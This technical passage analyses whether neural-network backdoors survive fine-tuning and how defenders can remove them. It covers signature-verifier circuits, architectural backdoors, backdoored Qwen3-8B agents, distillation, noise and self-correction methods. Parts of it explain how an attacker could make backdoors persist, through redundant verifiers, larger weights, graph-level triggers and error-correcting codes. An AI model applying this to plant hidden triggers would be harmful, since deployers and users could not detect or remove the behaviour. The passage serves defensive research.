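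Attacks of this kind on image models often fail when the user trains every layer on a different dataset. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide* that the success rates of earlier attacks could fall to between 1 and 3 per cent. Their own attack trains the network on the backdoor and a task like the user's together, then suppresses the backdoor before release. They tested it on satellite pictures, with the attacker and the user using different collections. After fine-tuning, the trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87 per cent of pictures of other scenes, compared with 18 per cent for the best earlier attack that aimed for a chosen answer.

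Those two figures count only pictures that the model did not already classify as parking lots. The usual measure has no such restriction and can overstate an attack's success. In a test on tissue slides with only two classes, "tumour" and "no tumour", one older attack scored 57 per cent by the usual measure and 2 per cent with the restriction.

These attacks work because clean training changes the weights that produce the backdoor. Clean training does not change the weights of a silent verifier, so fine-tuning could not complete an unfinished circuit or repair a broken one. None of these studies tried to activate an exact check this way.

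### Redundancy and watermarks

Huang and colleagues studied backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, acting as an agent that could send emails, delete files and transfer money. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal style of writing. After planting one backdoor, they fine-tuned the model to install a second, unrelated one. This erased the first backdoor in 56 per cent of 115 experiments and left it fully working in 15 per cent. In another 19 per cent, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action. In the rest, the first backdoor partly survived.

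When a model contained two to four backdoors from the start, later fine-tuning erased only 36 per cent of them. This is limited evidence that redundancy helps backdoors survive, because these backdoors were not copies of each other and had different triggers. Most of the additional survivors were weakened or redirected, so they did not do what the attacker wanted.

An attacker could apply the same idea by building several separate verifiers and letting any one of them activate the backdoor. They don't need a majority vote because a damaged hash circuit almost never accepts an invalid signature. But extra verifiers help only when each has a fair chance of surviving. In the earlier table for noise on the circuit's own connections, one Keccak hash was correct 30 per cent of the time at a noise level of 0.045. With three verifiers that fail independently, at least one would work 66 per cent of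 the time. At 0.05, one hash is correct 0.3 per cent of the time, and three verifiers raise the chance to only 1 per cent. Extra verifiers would not help against a rounding error shared by all three, and might not help against a change to the unit that joins them to the classifier, if they share one.

Watermarks have a different kind of redundancy. Fine-tuning hardly changed the fingerprint of Tang and colleagues, but it weakened the text watermarks in the *OpenStamp* tests. A text watermark usually makes certain word choices slightly more likely, and the owner looks for this bias over many words. If the bias per word is δ, the evidence from n words grows in proportion to

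δ × √n

If fine-tuning halves a watermark's bias, the owner needs four times as much text to reach the same confidence. The owner can therefore still identify the model from a weakened watermark by collecting more text, whereas a signature check cannot add up partial evidence.

### Logic stored outside the weights

A model also has an architecture, or computation graph, which specifies the operations it performs and how they connect. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the graph unchanged. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a backdoor into the graph, where it survives even if the user retrains the model from random weights.

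"Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks" describes a backdoor that uses a direct connection from the input image to a late layer of the network. Fixed operations along this connection output almost nothing for ordinary images and a very large value when a small black-and-white checkerboard appears, which disrupts all later computation. In the paper's experiment, this backdoor and two stored in the weights, one poisoned and one handcrafted, were planted in CIFAR-10 classifiers. All the weights were then reset, and the networks were trained to recognise faces. This training was repeated 50 times. The architectural trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The other two backdoors had no effect, as expected, because the reset had erased them.

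The detector has to work without trainable weights and should almost never activate by accident. If it often activates during training, the rest of the network can learn to cancel its output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also searched automatically for backdoored architectures, but the backdoors they found were weak, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of them within a few passes.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, reports the same contrast in other CIFAR-10 studies, where retraining could erase backdoors stored in weights but not those stored in the architecture. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) reports a consistent result from a small test by the security company HiddenLayer, in which a graph backdoor had a 100 per cent success rate after fine-tuning.

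Of the reasons for survival, this one applies most directly to a verification circuit. If the circuit is built from fixed operations, fine-tuning, weight decay and weight noise cannot alter its gates, so it does not need to tolerate errors in them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that fixed units can form NAND gates, which are enough to build any logic circuit, and describe the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues as an added component of this kind.

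Low-precision arithmetic can still cause errors by rounding the signals that pass through the fixed operations. A signature check also has to control the output after the user retrains the rest of the network. The checkerboard backdoor could cause mistakes, but the attacker could not choose the resulting class without knowing what the later weights would be. The check could avoid this problem by replacing the network's final output, provided the user keeps the classes in the order the attacker expects.

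If a user loads only the weights into her own version of the model, that version will not include the check, just as with signature checks in separate code. An inspector can also see an unusual path from the input to the output without examining the weights.

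## Removing a backdoor that cannot be found

A defender who has not found the signature verifier, and so cannot cut its output, has two options. She can damage the whole model slightly and hope that the backdoor breaks before the useful part does, or she can stop running the model as delivered and use only its answers. Without the key she cannot confirm afterwards that the backdoor is gone, so she needs an argument in advance that the method works.

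### When noise is enough

Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Let σ_task be the most noise she can add before accuracy drops further than she will accept. Let σ_trigger be the noise at which the trigger works no better than on a clean model with the same noise. Noise removes the backdoor without ruining the model if

σ_trigger < σ_task

The defender can measure σ_task on her own test data and does not need to know σ_trigger. If she adds as much noise as the task tolerates, she disables every backdoor that tolerates less noise than the task. The same condition applies to coarse rounding, with the rounding step in place of σ. But rounding is the weaker defense, because an attacker can choose weights that many formats store exactly.

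The table applies the condition to the backdoors discussed so far, using the earlier calculations and measurements.

| Backdoor | Noise that disables the trigger | Effect of that noise on the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keccak circuit with weights of 1 | 0.0015 | Changes a typical weight of 0.02 by 7.5% |
| The same circuit with weights of 10 | 0.015 | Changes a typical weight by 75% |
| Random cosine network, secret of length 10 | 0.05 | Cosines still agree 95% with their original values |
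| Frozen first layer, 1,000 inputs and 50 outputs | 0.03 | Changes the layer's outputs by about 3% |
| Direction between two classes | Usually more than the task can bear | At the accuracy limit, 44 of 55 points of advantage remain |

The cosine network and the frozen layer probably leave a usable gap between σ_trigger and σ_task. The direction between two classes, which Eggen and colleagues tested, mostly does not, because the classifier also relies on that direction to classify ordinary inputs. For the Keccak circuit, the gap depends on the host model, since some language models tolerate little random noise, as Altaf's test on Qwen3-0.6B showed.

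An attacker can close the gap by making the circuit's weights larger. The only drawback for her is that the circuit becomes easier to notice. The defender can avoid this problem by deleting units at random, because a deleted unit outputs zero however large its weights were. If the defender deletes one unit in 10,000, a Keccak circuit loses about 69 of its 690,000 gates. In any given hash, about half of those should output 1 but now output 0, so a valid signature has almost no chance of passing. Few ordinary networks would perform noticeably worse after losing so few units.

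Redundancy protects against deletion better than large weights do. If the circuit contains three copies of every gate and each gate adds up all three copies of its inputs, each gate has a margin of 1.5. Deleting one unit changes the sum by only 1, so the gate still gives the right output. With many copies and only two-input gates, the circuit could in principle lose up to a quarter of its units and still work. Deletion would probably break most models before it disabled a large enough circuit of this kind.

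The defender can add noise above σ_task if she retrains the model afterwards. Retraining restores the ordinary weights, but a silent verifier stays broken because it receives no gradients. Strong weight decay also works, because training pushes the useful weights back up while the verifier's weights keep shrinking. At the settings used earlier, an 11-input AND gate with a fixed threshold fails after about 4,700 steps, or about 470 with ten times the decay. The defender has to exempt the thresholds from decay and store the weights in 32 bits, since coarser formats would round away such small reductions.

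### Distilling the answers into a new network

Distillation can also start from a new network, the student, which the defender initializes with her own random weights and trains to reproduce the old model's answers. For the signature backdoor, a short proof shows that the student does not inherit the signature check.

Let C be the original classifier and B the same classifier with the signature check added. Imagine running one distillation procedure twice with the same random choices, once with C as the teacher and once with B. The two runs are identical until the procedure submits an input on which C and B disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can find such an input without the signing key, except with some negligible probability ε. In all other cases the two students receive the same answers and end up with exactly the same weights. For any event that concerns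 the student, therefore,

| Pr[event, taught by B] − Pr[event, taught by C] | ≤ ε

The event can be "a signed input produces the attacker's output", even though checking it requires the signing key. This makes the result stronger than the earlier proof that undetectable models stay undetectable after an edit, which covered only tests without the key. A student of C is trained without the verification key, so it processes a signature only as a string of unusual low-order digits.

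The proof compares B only with C, and the attacker may have built C as well. If C contains an ordinary patch backdoor, or if its outputs on ordinary inputs are biased, the student can learn the backdoor or the bias from the outputs.

### Signed inputs among the queries

The proof fails if the training queries include signed inputs. For example, the bank might distil its loan model on past applications, including some from Snoogle's customers. The student would then be trained on the attacker's chosen outputs for inputs with valid signatures.

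*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives reason to think that the student would still not learn the check. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule through labelled examples alone has, by definition, learned the rule from those examples. A rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples therefore cannot enter a model this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and it counted as a trigger if

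(w · x) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

for a secret list of weights w. In the easy version, w picked out a single position in the list. In the hard version, w was 16 random numbers. The table gives results after training on 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Secret rule | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 |
| 16 random weights | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 |

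The models memorised most of the hard examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, but gradient descent already failed at that size.

The bank would still have two problems. First, a student that has memorised an old signed application will approve it again if the customer resubmits it. Second, the digits that hold a signature look random, and the same digits in ordinary loan forms may not, so a student could learn to approve any form with random-looking digits there. That would be a backdoor anyone could use. Kaneko's experiment could not have shown this second problem, because its triggers and other inputs were equally random and only the rule separated them.

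The bank can avoid both problems by changing a few low-order digits of every application before querying the old model. The signature covers the rest of the form, so these changes invalidate the signature. This defense does not help if the attacker built the signature check to tolerate small changes, which Goldwasser and colleagues note is possible with error-correcting codes.

### Fresh weights and the cost of using them

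Kaneko lists the other routes by which a secret rule can reach a model: training inputs optimised against the rule, the randomness of training, the weights themselves, a secret supplied with the input, and an outside service. Distillation blocks most of these routes, but only if the defender starts from scratch. If the student begins as a copy of the old model, it already contains the verifier, and training on clean answers produces no gradient that would change it. If the student learns to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its answers, the proof no longer applies, because the verifier's gates are active on ordinary inputs too.

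The defender also needs her own architecture because, as *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* notes, a backdoor built into the old one remains until someone removes it. She needs her own random numbers too, because in the cosine network, the attacker tampered only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client who outsources training could supply the randomness herself, demand a proof that the trainer sampled it correctly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it jointly.

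Distilling a loan classifier takes almost no compute, but distilling a large language model takes about as much as the training that the user hoped to avoid. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, and training takes six. Distilling a model with 8 billion parameters into a student of the same size on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.4 × 10²² operations, or 44,000 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. With 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the same GPU would need 34 million hours. A smaller student or less text would reduce the compute, but would probably produce a less capable model.

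### Directions that every network learns

The proof does not extend to hidden-direction backdoors. It requires a clean model that gives the same answers as the backdoored one on every input anyone can find, but the spike these backdoors add to the weights slightly changes the scores of ordinary inputs.

Fresh random weights remove two of these backdoors for a simpler reason, which is that the attacker's secret works only with the original weights. In the design by Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker hides the secret only in the first layer. If the defender draws a new first layer and retrains the rest, the attacker's vector changes the layer's outputs about as much as any other vector of +1s and −1s would. The new layer has near-collisions of its own, but nobody knows them and no efficient algorithm can find them. The same remedy works for the cosine network, because the old secret shifts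 each new cosine by an unrelated angle.

Trained classifiers are harder to protect. Eggen and colleagues argue that every network that learns to separate two classes must contain a direction between them, so an attacker can look for that direction without planting anything. A student that learns the same task will learn a similar direction. Distillation removes the amplification that the attacker added but leaves the natural weakness. In several of the cases described earlier, that weakness was enough for the trigger to fool even the clean model most of the time. A student might resist the trigger somewhat better than that clean model, because the attacker optimised the trigger against the image encoder that the clean and backdoored models shared, and a student would have a different encoder.

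Resetting only the last layer should have a similar effect with much less computation. In ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, the attack by Choudhary and colleagues changes only the final layer, so replacing that layer's weights with random ones and training them on clean images erases the planted coefficients. The fine-tuning they tested started from the planted weights and often left the trigger working. After a reset, the trigger should work about as often as it does on a clean model. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

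### Tests on ordinary backdoors

Most published tests of distillation as a defence concern ordinary backdoors and start from the backdoored network's own weights. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) compared its repair method with several others on image classifiers. Two methods that it classes as distillation, NAD and I-BAU, removed at least about as much of the backdoor as its own method, but they left clean accuracy at 64.5 and 54.6 per cent. Pruning preserved accuracy but left an average attack success rate of 32 per cent. The paper's own method left an average of 19.9 per cent and a median of 9.7 per cent, with the best clean accuracy of any method. That method must first identify the class that the backdoor targets, and these figures cover only the cases where it did so correctly.

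*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors from language models, but it needs even more information, because the defender must already know both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. Neither method suits a signature backdoor, because a defender who collected signed inputs would not learn from them how to make another.

Longer retraining on clean data only slowly weakened the learned backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, and it does not weaken a silent verifier unless weight decay or a smooth activation changes the circuit. Resetting every weight is more reliable, and it erased both weight-based backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested.

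### Correcting answers without looking for the backdoor

Distillation and resets still require training. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) asked whether a defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it, and with less work than training a new model. They compared this to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

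The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The errors depend on the inputs, and the user has replaced her original input with random ones. She repeats the process with new values of u and takes the most common answer.

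The definition of security requires the corrected model to be nearly the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. The defender first describes a distribution of acceptable clean models that does not depend on the suspect model, and the procedure's output must be close to that distribution. The procedure requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small random sample. The only security assumption is that the true answers follow a known kind of pattern.

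One of their methods applies when the inputs are n values of +1 or −1, all equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some chosen values. The method assumes that the true answers are close to a function h in which every parity has either weight zero or a weight of size at least τ. It then has two steps:

1. Query the suspect model and use a standard algorithm (Goldreich–Levin) to list the parities with large weights.
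2. Discard the model's weights and estimate each weight again from trusted labelled data.

The attacker could influence only the list, and the accuracy requirement prevents this. If the model and h each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², their weights for any parity differ by at most τ/3. Every parity in h therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and every other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. A cut-off between these values gives the same list whatever the attacker did. A signature check does not affect the list because a random input almost never contains a valid signature.

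This is faster than learning from examples for some useful functions, such as decision trees with about log₂ n levels. But for such trees it requires a model that is wrong on at most one input in 36n², or one in 360,000 if n is 100.

Another method corrects one answer at a time, for tasks where the answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. For an input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*. She runs the model on both points, extends the line through the two answers to x*, repeats this and takes the median. The points are sampled so that each one, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so the attacker can't corrupt the answers there without lowering the model's accuracy, which the defender has checked. She needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables n, whereas learning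 a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

Extending a line magnifies errors, so for an answer accurate to within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. The method also works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line, but the error factor grows from 20n to about 4(80nd²)ᵈ. For a quadratic function of five variables, that is about ten million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a factor of n raised to a power proportional to d is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

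Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every task. If the true answers follow no pattern, asking the model about one input reveals nothing about other inputs, and the defender might as well collect labelled examples. Real tasks lie between these extremes, and nobody has shown that image recognition or language has the structure these methods need. The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, but photographs and loan applications aren't. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether access to the weights would help.

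In 2024, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the function and the defender must recognise a triggered input when it arrives. According to Kaneko's summary, the defender can win efficiently whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, but not against general circuits if the attacker can obfuscate them.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Input smoothing also leaves the model unchanged. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged outputs for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most

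(3.84/σ) × distance between x and x′

This holds for any model, including a malicious one, but the noise can reduce accuracy. For an input with d coordinates, the average error can rise by up to 2Lσ√d, where L measures how fast the true answer changes with the input. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, because the trigger may still work if there is too little noise, and too much makes the model useless.

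The guarantee is too weak to use for the signature hidden in a colour image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing the last bit of 513 values moves the image a distance of 0.089. To keep the output from changing by more than 0.1, the formula requires noise with σ = 3.4, which would completely obscure the picture. In practice, noise of 0.01 scrambles the last bits enough to make the signature invalid. But an attacker who expects this can use an error-correcting code and a larger trigger.

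Smoothing also makes every prediction slower. To estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence, the defender has to run the model about 1,060 times.

Even with the right amount of noise, smoothing protects only against small changes that flip an answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose fraud detector contains a secret list of favoured people. The attacker can make the model wrong on a favoured person's tax return and on everything close to it, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The model then gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy of the return. Their own methods avoid this by querying points across the whole range of inputs, which works only because the assumed pattern connects distant answers to the one the defender wants.
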